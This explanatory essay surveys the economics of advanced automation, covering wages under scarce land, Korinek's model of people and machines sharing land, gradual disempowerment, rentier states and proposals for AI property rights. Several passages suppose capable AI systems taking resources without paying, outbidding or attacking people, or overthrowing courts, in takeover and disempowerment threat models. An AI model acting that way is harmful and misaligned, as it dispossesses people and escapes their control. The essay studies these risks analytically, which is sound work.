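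The example needs some special assumptions. Freni and Salvadori show in *Ricardo on Machinery* (2016) that it works if, for instance, the machine suits only land that is better than the worst land in use. Landlords then collect any extra output as higher rent. If they spend it on goods that workers make without equipment, total employment recovers once the extra rent reaches £8,250 a year. The number of people who can earn a living then depends on what landlords buy. Ricardo similarly wrote that workers should prefer a landlord who keeps many servants to one who buys fine furniture.

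Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery, because he expected cheaper goods to let capitalists save more and eventually hire more people. He also warned that a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad, which would be worse for workers, because capital at home always needs some labour. Even a machine, he wrote, "cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour". That would no longer be true if machines could make more machines without human workers.

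Another of his examples is closer to a contest over land. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would get a larger crop if he used the food of 50 of them to support horses instead, so he makes the switch. Unless the larger crop lets him feed the men as well as the horses, some of the men lose their livelihood because their food now goes to the horses.

### Horses and their feed

A century later, engines replaced the horses. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, according to the passage accompanying Transport Geography's *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. According to the same passage, there was always a wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it would not have paid for their feed.

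*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from almost 26 million in 1920 to under 3.4 million in 1958. The decline sped up, with the number falling 44% over the first twenty years, 46% over the next ten and 57% over the last eight. About half of the animals that left farms in 1956 became food for other animals, mostly dogs and cats.

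The later decline in the number of American horses and mules would have been hard to predict from earlier figures. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even though railways and the telegraph had already taken over some of the animals' work.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He wrote that smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch to tractors, and that lower wages can likewise delay automation. But tractors can keep improving, while rations and wages can fall only so far.

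The economist Albrecht thinks the comparison between people and horses fails because people can do many more kinds of work. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) supposes that 85% of spending goes to things that need no human work. If labour accounts for at least 30% of the cost of the rest, such as elder care and live performance, it still receives at least 4.5% of all spending.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks human work will lose all its value. But most horses disappeared once their work was worth less than their feed, even though it still had some value. If labour's share of output fell from 60% to 4.5%, output would have to grow 13-fold just to keep total wages the same, and wages would also have to keep up with the price of food.

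Leontief saw a different limit to the comparison. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he wrote that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and vote. He later joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt and can own capital. People who owned enough capital would not need a job.

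### People and machines on the same land

Korinek works out what such ownership is worth in his model of people and machines that share a fixed amount of land. Both multiply when they receive more than their upkeep and die out when they receive less, as Thomas Malthus thought human populations did. In the simplest version, machines do the same work as people:

Y = T^a × (A^h L^h + A^m L^m)^(1−a)

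As before, T is land and A is productivity, while L is now the number of people or machines. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent.

Suppose a is 0.5, there is one unit of land, a machine does four times the work of a person, and each person or machine needs one unit of output as upkeep. Without machines, output is the square root of the number of people, so the population settles at 1. (One unit could stand for a billion people.)

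If people own the land, they add machines until one more would produce only its own upkeep. At that point, people and machines together do 4 units of work and produce 2 units of output, enough to support 4/3 people and two-thirds of a machine. If machines own the land and keep the rent, they multiply until there are four of them and output is 4. An additional person would then add only 0.125 to output, an eighth of what a person needs to survive.

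The model also covers divided ownership:

| Who owns the land | People | Machines | Output | Wage per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, and there are no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| People own 56%, machines 44% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.125 |

Machines are equally productive in the last three rows, so only ownership determines whether people thrive or disappear. Output is highest where no people are left, so someone who watched only total output would think the economy was improving.

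Wages are below subsistence in every row. Even without machines, people get half of their living from rent. When people own the land and use machines, each person earns 0.25 from work and receives 0.75 in rent. Someone without land would starve in that economy, although it supports more people than any other. So even if people as a group own the land, each person needs some of the rent, or a transfer from those who receive it.

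Better machines widen this gap. Suppose the number of people stays at 1 and they own all the land. Raising machine productivity from 4 to 100 then raises each person's combined wages and rent from 1.25 to 25, of which only 0.01 is wages.

In this model, a machine helps people only if it does at least twice the work of a person. A less productive machine would add less to output than its upkeep, so the people who owned the land would not keep it.

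The Malthusian assumption fits machines better than people, who have mostly had fewer children as they grew richer. But the wage of 0.25 does not require the assumption to hold for people. However many people there are, landlords can always add machines, so nobody will pay a person more than a quarter of a machine's upkeep.

### What could keep people alive in the model

Korinek also proves a more general result. In an economy with many goods, where machines keep getting more productive, the number of people and the output that one more person adds both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds.

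One condition is that machines never own property, so that people keep all the rent. In the example, this protects people's incomes but not their wages. Korinek thinks this condition could fail even if everyone respected property law, because machines might earn more or save more patiently than people and buy resources with the money. A landowner who leases a field to a machine company still has a claim on its output, but if she sells the field and spends the money, she leaves nothing to her children. Machines might also take resources without paying, as computer viruses already do.

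People would also survive if machines had no use for any of the scarce things that human goods require. This may be roughly true for a long time, since machines do not need fertile soil or rain, and solar panels work well in deserts. But solar panels can also be built on farmland. Suppose an acre feeds one person and rents for $200 a year. If a power company offers $20,000 a year for it, a farmer who wants to keep growing food there has to charge each customer $20,000 a year for the land alone. Growing crops indoors would save land, but the lamps would compete with the machines for electricity.

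The remaining condition is that machines cannot do without some kind of human work, such as the repairs in Lo and Zhao's model. A barber whose customers are all people has no such protection, because his customers may be losing their own incomes. The machines or their owners would also have a strong reason to find a substitute for the human work they need, as with the people who help to make robots in Ray and Mookherjee's model.

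People who enhance their own intelligence, as well as machines, could bid away the resources that others need. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) discuss how humanity might escape a possible "Malthusian destiny". According to the Darden School of Business, they consider one scenario with autonomous machines and another in which the richest people use technology to make themselves far more intelligent. In both, the more productive group takes a growing share of scarce resources and pushes most people below subsistence.

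Ordinary rich people could have the same effect without enhancing themselves. If they own the robots and want more robots, they can outbid poorer people for land even while humans still own all the wealth. The outcome then depends on how the rich use their rent. Korinek and Stiglitz think that, under plausible conditions, taxes could compensate the losers without distorting the economy.

### How scarce land changes wages

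In models without a fixed factor such as land, machines often raise wages. Scarce land weakens or reverses this effect because each additional machine on the same land adds less to output.

An early model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* has this feature, though it does not mention land. Doubling every input less than doubles output. Once it pays to build machines that can do human jobs, wages fall as fast as the price of computers, which he assumes halves every two years. Meanwhile, the economy doubles about every 18 months.

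After ten years, someone who started with $50,000 from work and $10,000 from property would earn a wage of about $1,600. Her property would pay about $775,000 if people had kept the same share of all capital. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a person needs to survive if machines can operate on less. Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* summarizes his view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who expected growing populations to become richer.

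In Hanson's model, wages would recover if buyers kept spending a fixed share of output, such as 5%, on services that only people can provide. But most buyers would live on property income, so workers without property would still depend on how the owners used their money.

Trammell and Korinek include land explicitly and give it a fixed share of output. If technology improves machines and people at the same rate, wages would rise without a land constraint. When land is limited, investors respond to each improvement by adding machines until the return falls back to the level savers require. The extra machines crowd the land, which pushes wages back to where they started.

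If only machines improve, the outcome depends on how easily they replace people. Trammell and Korinek's formula gives these wages after output has grown a thousandfold, with a starting wage of 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | No scarce land | Land receives 5% | Land receives 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 26 | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |

If land receives only 5% of output, it makes little difference to wages unless machines are nearly perfect substitutes for people (wages fall if the elasticity of substitution is above 20). At 30%, land makes a large difference however easily machines can substitute for people.

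These wages are measured in goods in general, but land becomes much more expensive. Because land receives a fixed share of output, its rent also rises a thousandfold. Suppose a household starts with a wage of 100 and pays 1 for the land that grows its food. Later, the same land costs 1,000. With a land share of 5% and an elasticity of 2, the wage rises to about 2,600, so the household can still eat. With an elasticity of 5, the wage triples to about 300, but the household cannot afford its food unless farmers have found a way to use much less land.

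### How far away is the limit?

Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources, and that share is not noticeably rising, according to an estimate by Eden and Kuruc that Trammell and Korinek cite. Trammell and Korinek also report that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Rare metals are unlikely to set a permanent limit, because the earth's crust contains plenty of them at low concentrations, and machines could extract them with enough energy.

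Land's small share of income matters a great deal in Korinek's model. The example above gave landowners half of output. If they received 5% instead, the number of machines on machine-owned land would settle at about 275 billion times the original number of people, rather than four times. On those assumptions, a shortage of land would not stop the machines from multiplying for a very long time.

But those assumptions let machines substitute for land fairly easily. If machines cannot substitute easily, land's share of income could rise quickly from a low starting point. For example, if land receives 5% of income today, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 0.5, and everything else grows a hundredfold, land's share rises to 84%. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however much everything else grows. Today's low share is therefore good evidence that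 resources are not scarce yet, but weaker evidence about a much larger economy.

Sunlight would allow about a 5,000-fold increase in energy use, or about 12 doublings. At 2% growth a year, that would take more than four centuries. If energy use doubled every 18 months, about as fast as Binder's automated economy could grow before people consume anything, it would take 18 years. Solar panels that covered all the world's land and captured a fifth of the light would allow only about eight doublings, or 12 years, and would leave no room for farms. Growth would probably slow well before then, and machines might use energy more efficiently or collect sunlight in space. Still, people would have much less time to prepare for a limit than its size suggests.

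Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes two shortages that could lower wages, first of capital and later of land. In the short term, it may be easier for companies to add AI systems than factories and equipment, so wages could fall because too many workers, human and artificial, share too little capital. Investment can fix this shortage, and new technology might keep wages up in the meantime. But Epoch AI thinks it very plausible that wages will fall below subsistence in the long run, because investment cannot create more land and technological progress may eventually slow down.

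### Data centres and the price of power

In 2018, Korinek saw early signs of competition for resources, listing rising programmer pay and Silicon Valley land prices among the developments that fit his model. The Darden School of Business reports that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms that year. US imports of large computers alone are now many times that amount, and those computers all need electricity.

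Silicon Valley land is expensive because many companies want to be near one another, so its price indicates little about the supply of land in general. Similarly, electricity can be expensive near a cluster of data centres without being scarce elsewhere.

Suppose a region's power stations can supply 100 units of electricity, and homes and businesses use 90. A new data centre needs 20, and its owner will pay almost any price, so the other users have to cut back to 80. If each 1% cut in their use takes a 5% rise in price, the price goes up by about 80%. A household's annual bill rises from $1,500 to about $2,400, for less electricity. The household is worse off in absolute terms, and a poor one may have to give up heating or food.

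The high price also gives companies a reason to build power stations and transmission lines. Once they do, the price falls back towards the cost of new supply. This may take years, and local opposition or slow permits could delay it further. But the shortage comes from a lack of equipment, which people or machines can build.

If the limit were general, electricity would stay expensive even after builders had years to respond, in regions with and without data centres. Farmland would also become more expensive as power companies bid for it, and the share of income that goes to natural resources would rise well above 5%.

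## Would property rights outlast people's economic usefulness?

A farmer who refuses a power company's offer can keep her field only if courts and police keep the company off it. Shares depend on enforcement even more, since most people hold them as entries in a database that a bank or broker maintains. Economic models of automation usually assume that this enforcement continues whatever happens to people's work.

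In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists several assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated. Three of them are that people remain the main owners of capital, that they can still invest sensibly when machines are far smarter than they are, and that the law protects private property forever and at any scale. Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusions follow if all the assumptions hold, but he sees little reason to expect that they will. If each of these three had an independent 70% chance of holding, the chance that all three held would be about one in three.

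Mowshowitz also quotes Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, who says people first comfort themselves with the belief that their labour will always be valuable. When that becomes hard to believe, they fall back on the idea that "private property will always be sacred and human".

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments look after people partly because they need them. Elections matter too, but even a dictator needs people to pay taxes, carry weapons and staff offices. AI could replace people in each of these roles:

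| What governments need from people | How this protects people | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on their work | Governments gain when people are educated and productive | Taxes on AI companies' profits |
| Soldiers and police | They can refuse orders, and they come from the population they control | Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons |
| Officials and judges | They use their own judgement in applying the law | AI systems that draft and interpret laws |

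Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who thought governments became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers, for example, gave governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote.

As machines take over more of the economy, the government collects less tax from people's work, so it gains less from keeping them productive. As machines take over policing, protests become easier to predict and suppress. People may still vote, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the existing laws mean. By then, a government loses very little by taking away people's rights, including their property rights.

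All of this can happen without anyone planning it. An army may adopt AI because a rival country has, and a tax office may adopt it because it is cheaper than clerks. The obvious remedy is for the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but that would give the government power over its citizens, because they would depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on their taxes.

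Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss from a more severe, absolute one. In a relative loss, people are richer than today and enjoy good public services and little crime, but they have hardly any influence over what the economy produces or how the state treats them. In an absolute loss, they cannot afford necessities or have lost basic freedoms.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in people either because the investment pays or because people could threaten their hold on power. Suppose a government spends 5 on schools and later collects 8 in additional tax because the pupils earn more. If AI takes most of the jobs and the additional tax falls to 1, the government loses 4. If it then cuts school spending, people will have fewer skills and less bargaining power, which gives the government even less reason to spend on them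 later.

Competition between countries makes this worse, because a country that taxes AI companies to support its people may fall behind one that lets the companies reinvest. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* observes that democracies redistribute partly because national power depends on a strong economy. Drago and Laine add that a preference for human workers may not help. Parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would have a financial reason to fund the schools.

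They suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose towards the 75% that Saudi Arabia gets from oil, they would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

But Drago and Laine do not expect property rights to collapse. They expect people who own a lot of capital when AI replaces labour to keep their advantage permanently, and landlords and energy companies to earn more than ever. The scenario they describe therefore mainly threatens wages, schools and benefits, whereas the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* threatens owners as well.

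Under both arguments, governments would have less reason to support people, but supporting them might also become much cheaper. If support costs 20% of output and output grows tenfold, the same support would cost 2%. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could make everyone rich if people could still enforce it. At that price, weak motives such as habit or sympathy might be enough to keep governments supporting people, though perhaps not if competition for land and energy made people expensive to feed.

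### Oil states and pensioners

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. In *Politics of the resource curse*, Ross credits the modern meaning of the term to Hossein Mahdavy, who in 1970 defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. These rents usually come from oil.

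These states treat their people very differently. In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

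Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to enrich themselves and neglect everyone else unless they see a threat to their rule. Oman fits this explanation, since its sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and needed to win people over. If Eibl and Hertog are right, an AI-run police force would weaken rulers' reason to share wealth, because it would remove much of the threat that people could pose to them.

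Norway is the most hopeful example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norwegians also still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can share a windfall, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a country whose government does not need its citizens at all.

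Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Ross is best known for finding that oil helps authoritarian governments survive, and most published studies agree that it has harmful political effects. But some careful studies find no effect, or find one only in certain places or only since the 1970s oil price rises.

The small Gulf monarchies are evidence that people can keep a claim on wealth even when their work is not needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, yet citizens receive the generous benefits and secure public jobs because of their citizenship. The foreign workers' situation is a warning, though, since being needed has not given them much of a claim on the oil wealth. Drago and Laine point out that payments from AI profits would also be hard to extend to non-citizens, which would leave out people in countries that own little AI.

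The risk from AI is probably greater than the experience of oil states suggests. Oil states still need people to pump the oil and staff the army and ministries, and their rulers have a reason to develop other industries because they know the oil may run out. AI might remove both reasons to invest in people.

Pensioners in rich democracies also hold large claims without working. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1960 that workers have no property right to future Social Security benefits, so Congress can cut them. Politicians rarely try, because pensioners vote. Younger people also support the system, since they would otherwise have to look after their parents and they expect to grow old themselves.

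Some of this protection would weaken if machines did all the work. People would still want their parents supported, but the owners of machines would increasingly pay for the system, and they would not expect to need a public pension. People's claims would then depend almost entirely on their votes, which can protect those claims only while elections decide what governments do.

### Aristocrats and industrialists

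People could lose their economic position even if nobody took their property. Beren Millidge, who writes about AI on his website, compares humanity's prospects with the decline of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and controlled the government. Industrialists displaced them within one or two centuries, even though factories, canals and railways needed large investments and landowners should have been ideally placed to own them.

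Millidge suggests several reasons why landowners did not capture more of the gains from industrialization. The most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and most of the growth happened in new firms. It was hard to invest broadly in these firms, and many founders needed so little outside money that they kept most of the gains. Landlords also knew what a field could yield but not what a factory could earn, so they could not charge industrialists the full value of the site. Even landowners who invested in firms had limited control over them, because managers know far more about a firm than its shareholders do.

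His central argument is that existing owners must capture all new growth to keep their share. Suppose they start with everything, the economy doubles ten times, and newcomers capture some of the growth on the old owners' capital and all of the growth on their own. With starting wealth of 1, the total at the end is 1,024:

| Growth on old owners' capital that newcomers capture | Old owners' wealth | Old owners' share |
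|---|---|---|
| 1% | 974 | 95% |
| 10% | 613 | 60% |
| 50% | 58 | 6% |

In the bottom row, the old owners are 58 times richer but have lost nearly all of their relative position. Millidge similarly thinks people will probably live much better than today for a long time while their share of the economy shrinks.

The British case supports him on relative decline, although he gives no figures for how many landowners moved their money into industry. How well landowners did depended a great deal on what lay on or under their land. Among those who did well, the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff to export coal from South Wales, and the Grosvenor family, whose fields became the London districts of Mayfair and Belgravia, is still among the richest in the country. Families that depended on farm rents suffered most, because those rents fell when cheap American grain arrived in the 1870s.

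British landowners mostly kept their legal titles even as they lost control of the state. Parliament extended the vote and later taxed large inheritances, but it did not confiscate their estates. This is reassuring about the risk of outright seizure, but the landowners' rivals also owned property and relied on the same courts.

The comparison is also limited because industrialists could own factories, while an AI system cannot own anything today. If an AI system finds a profitable new business, the gain goes to the shareholders of the company that runs the system. As with a family trust, this could concentrate wealth without reducing the human share, unless AI systems gained legal title or their owners lost control of them.

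### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel accept that people may lose the power that comes from being needed. According to one influential theory, democracy spread because industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. If AI takes that power away, democracy might disappear too. But they argue that power can also come from "being sufficient for destruction". A person whose work is worthless might still be able to engineer a virus, for instance, and threaten to release it unless the rich paid him $100,000 a year.

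They do not recommend blackmail, but they think that with some imagination a society could give everyone enough power to demand a say, though not enough to bring down the world. They compare this to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and now requires going to the gym.

Kulveit replies, in Mowshowitz's summary, that people's share of useful military power will fall to zero along with their share of capital, and that their threats will then stop working and they will lose control of the state. This argument is strong if AI improves defence as much as attack. Threatening to release a virus gives people little leverage over machines that cannot catch it, and a government that fears such threats has a reason to watch everybody more closely. Even a successful threat would benefit only the people who made it.

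Still, weak groups can inflict losses on those who confiscate their property. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, cites insurgencies as an example in Daniel Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Filan adds that people could do more damage by attacking machines' possessions as those possessions become more valuable, unless security improves too.

The threat of resistance is a weaker deterrent to confiscation when people own more. Suppose total wealth is 100 and resistance would destroy 10 on average. Whoever confiscated people's property would gain 40 if people owned 50, but lose 5 if they owned 5. Owning a smaller share of total wealth may therefore be safer. The most dangerous period would be when people still owned much of the economy but could no longer defend it. Mowshowitz notes that groups with great wealth and little power have often lost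 their property.

People might also act long before then. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for treating society as passive. He argues that both describe feedback that worsens the problem but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protest movements and changes in public opinion. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on the AI industry and people who have lost their jobs or independence to it. Many of those losing work would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than earlier displaced workers did.

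Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. He thinks the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy could each slow or redirect the spread of AI, in very different ways. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology arrives, which he calls a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline, but weaker evidence that people would win. Jedlička's own examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and he admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt too, but they expect AI surveillance to make it much harder. The two views are compatible if resistance can work while governments still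 need workers and soldiers but becomes much less effective afterwards.

### Would machine owners defend human property?

Those who control the machines might protect everyone's property out of self-interest. Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that confiscation makes every owner fear being next. He applies this to AI systems that have lasting goals and own property, but much of the reasoning also applies to people who own machines.

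His example is Alaska, where all the property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and divide that property among themselves. He thinks they don't because people in every other state would then wonder whether their property would be taken next, and would have less reason to work and invest.

Assadi also cites Russia after the Bolsheviks took over in 1917 and seized nearly all land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their people. The episode illustrates how much an economy can lose when nobody's property is safe, though confiscation does not explain the whole collapse, because Russia was also fighting a civil war for much of that time.

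Filan objects that this reasoning does not obviously cover people who produce nothing. Taking a factory from someone who runs it discourages others from running factories, but taking land from someone who only collects rent might discourage nobody, if every useful owner could see that the rule applied only to useless ones.

Assadi replies that today's useful machines will become useless too. Suppose there are three generations of AI, each more capable than the last. The oldest can still do some work, but it will one day be obsolete and live on its savings. If machines agree that owners who no longer work may have their property taken, the oldest generation can expect to lose its own savings when it becomes obsolete. It should therefore defend human property, and the next generation should do so for the same reason.

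This requires AI to keep improving for a long time and older systems to stay separate from newer ones. An AI system that could upgrade itself whenever something better came along would never need to retire. Assadi asks why people could not upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks that would be much harder, because engineers can inspect and change an AI system far more easily than a brain.

Owners can also agree to protect property rights among themselves and deny them to another group. British settlers in Tasmania took the island from its Aboriginal people while respecting one another's titles to the same land. They did not fear being next, because everyone could tell a settler from an Aboriginal person. The distinction between people and machines would be at least as clear. Using it to exclude people would be harder if the property of people and AI systems were thoroughly mixed, for example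 through shares in the same companies, because an attack on the human shares could then alarm the other shareholders.

### Legal rights for AI

Under present law, AI systems are property. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib says they belong to the people who buy them or the companies that make them. Companies are not human either, but they can own land, sign contracts and sue. An AI system may manage a company's assets, but the company owns them, and people can own shares in the company.

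Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the basic legal identity that owners need. Such an identity has always depended on public institutions. In ancient Athens, for example, only registered citizens could own land or enforce a contract in court.

Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to fit AI agents into the law. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for actions they could not foresee, and AI agents are hard to predict. The second way, which resembles the proposed A-corp, is to make the agent itself a legal person, with its own assets that a court could seize if the agent caused harm.

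Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, favour giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They argue that the present law puts people and capable AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. These numbers illustrate the problem, with the AI's payoff first:

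| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| AI attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Legal rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly. Suppose each side gains 1 a year from trade, starting next year, while they stay at peace, and values next year's gains at 90% of this year's. Future trade is then worth 9 to each side, which raises the value of keeping the peace to 12, compared with 5 for a surprise attack. Legal rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, because attacking is still the best response to an attack.

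The result depends on people having something to sell. If trading with them brought the AI only 0.1 a year, peace would be worth 3.9 and the AI would again gain more by attacking. Salib and Goldstein's proposal may therefore work best while AI systems still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centres, and fail once people stop being useful. Assadi tries to avoid this problem with a version in which AI systems need nothing from people and respect human property only because they want property in general to be safe. His proposal therefore depends entirely on AI systems fearing that their own property would be taken next.

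Legal property rights would also offer little security if either people or AI systems doubted that the other would respect them. A legislature that grants property rights to AI can repeal them, and an AI system strong enough to overthrow the courts may not need their protection.

Another reason for granting these rights is economic growth. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that contract and property rights for AI workers would lead to better economic outcomes, in an economy that might advance as much as it did during the Industrial Revolution. Assadi adds that giving AI systems a right to wages would give companies a stronger reason to make those systems trustworthy, since a company could recover its training costs only if its systems chose to hand over some of their pay. But a system that willingly handed over everything would have no property to protect.

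Granting AI systems property rights would also create the formidable competitor described in the earlier arithmetic, an owner that need not spend anything on living. Mowshowitz expects AI systems with property rights to end up with all the capital even if they respect all human property rights. Millidge would rather not allow AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. People who followed Salib and Goldstein's advice would accept a shrinking share of the economic surplus in the hope of making the amount they receive more secure.

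## What would entitle people to a share if they add little to output?

Suppose machines do all the work in an economy of 100 people, and ten of those people own everything. The economy produces 1,000 a year beyond what it needs to replace whatever wears out. The owners receive 50 of this as rent on land and other natural resources and 950 as income from machines. What, if anything, do they owe the other 90 people?

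A common answer is that the 90 should get a basic income because they can no longer earn a living. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, points out that this answer does not question the assumption that the ten are entitled to everything the machines earn. The payment then resembles today's welfare benefits, and it has no means test only because almost everyone would pass one. If the 90 have a right to part of the income, they are owed the payment and have grounds to complain if it is too small. Nieswandt doubted that most work would disappear, partly because AI researchers then expected AI to stay limited to narrow, repetitive tasks. That forecast now looks wrong, but her point about entitlement does not depend on it.

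### Payment for what one produces

In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark tried to prove that frictionless competition would give every "agent of production" the wealth it creates. Workers would receive the marginal product of labour, and owners the marginal product of capital. Fiorito and Vatiero explain in *On John Bates Clark* that he thought this gave the payments an ethical basis. By his standard, the ten owe the 90 nothing, because one more worker would add nothing to output.

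Amartya Sen attacked this reasoning in a 1982 review of a book by Peter Bauer, a development economist who thought that people normally earn their incomes by producing more. In passages that Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014) reprints, Sen accepts that marginal products help in deciding where to use additional resources, but denies that they show how much each resource produced. In the bakery described earlier, the bakers receive 66 of the 106 loaves. But neither the bakers nor the ovens could produce any loaves without the other, so either could be credited with all 106.

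Full automation ends that dispute because people no longer take part in production, but it makes another of Sen's objections more important. He accused Bauer of treating "owning more productive resources" as the same as "being more productive". A robot makes the same number of chairs whether its owner built it or inherited it. Bauer answered in The New York Review of Books that resources are productive only when someone deploys them. That is a fair defence of a factory owner who decides what to build and where, but it would not help the ten if machines made those decisions too.

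Some owners did contribute, by saving. A woman who went without holidays to pay for a robot helped bring it into existence, and she has a reasonable claim to some return from whoever uses it. Grandchildren who inherit the robot would need a different argument, because they did not do the saving. Nieswandt also asks whether we would have to pay robots that could do everything a person can. If robots can have claims, and if only contribution mattered, their claim would be stronger than that of the ten or the 90.

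### Labour as the source of value

Marx thought that workers create all new value and that machines only pass on the value that went into making them. Suppose a machine takes 1,000 hours to build and makes 10,000 shirts, so it passes on 0.1 hours to each shirt. A worker adds another 0.4 hours per shirt and receives wages worth 0.2 hours. The employer keeps the remaining 0.2 hours as surplus value, and many socialists have concluded that he owes it to the worker. The complaint is about her share as well as her living standard, because pay can buy more and more while most of the gains from machinery still go to capital (Oxford University Press, 2017).

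If machines build the machines and sew the shirts, all these figures fall to zero. The shirts are as warm as before, but in Marx's terms they contain no value, and the 90 have no unpaid labour to claim for. Under this theory, workers' claim on the whole surplus therefore ends when they stop working.

Many defenders of Marx reply that machines cannot fully take over what labour does. In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Wright (2021) holds that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit, because people have "universal causal powers" while each machine has only particular ones. A robot taxi driver, for example, can carry passengers but may not notice a new market for rides. In a reply in *Cosmonaut*, he accepts that a better robot might notice it, but says only people could then upgrade that robot. That is no longer a safe assumption, since AI systems already do part of the research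 on their own successors.

The philosopher George Caffentzis, whose essay on why machines cannot create value appears in *In letters of blood and fire* (2013), argued that machines might copy any skill, but workers, unlike machines, can refuse to work. This power to refuse explains why employers have to bargain with workers, but a strike would not disrupt an economy that had stopped employing anyone.

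Other Marxists doubt that labour has to be human. Cockshott and Renaud (2016), in *Humans robots values*, ask whether modern biology still supports a distinction between human and non-human work, although they also cite a cloth-folding robot as a counter-example to the idea of a universal machine. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power*, go further and consider AI that could take the place of labour in Marx's theory. Capitalism might then continue with people as a "human surplus species", as Khreiche puts it in *Book Review*.

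Wright's claim is also hard to reconcile with the earlier example, in which machines and power earned a return without any human work. If profit means what owners receive, it does not require workers.

The Marxist economist John Roemer's version of the complaint does not depend on where value comes from. As Cordelli summarises it in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, exploitation is unjust if the accumulation behind it was unfair. On that view, what the ten owe depends on how they acquired the machines.

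### How the owners got their property

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick developed this into a general theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly from nature or received by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it. If there was theft or fraud along the way, someone owes compensation.

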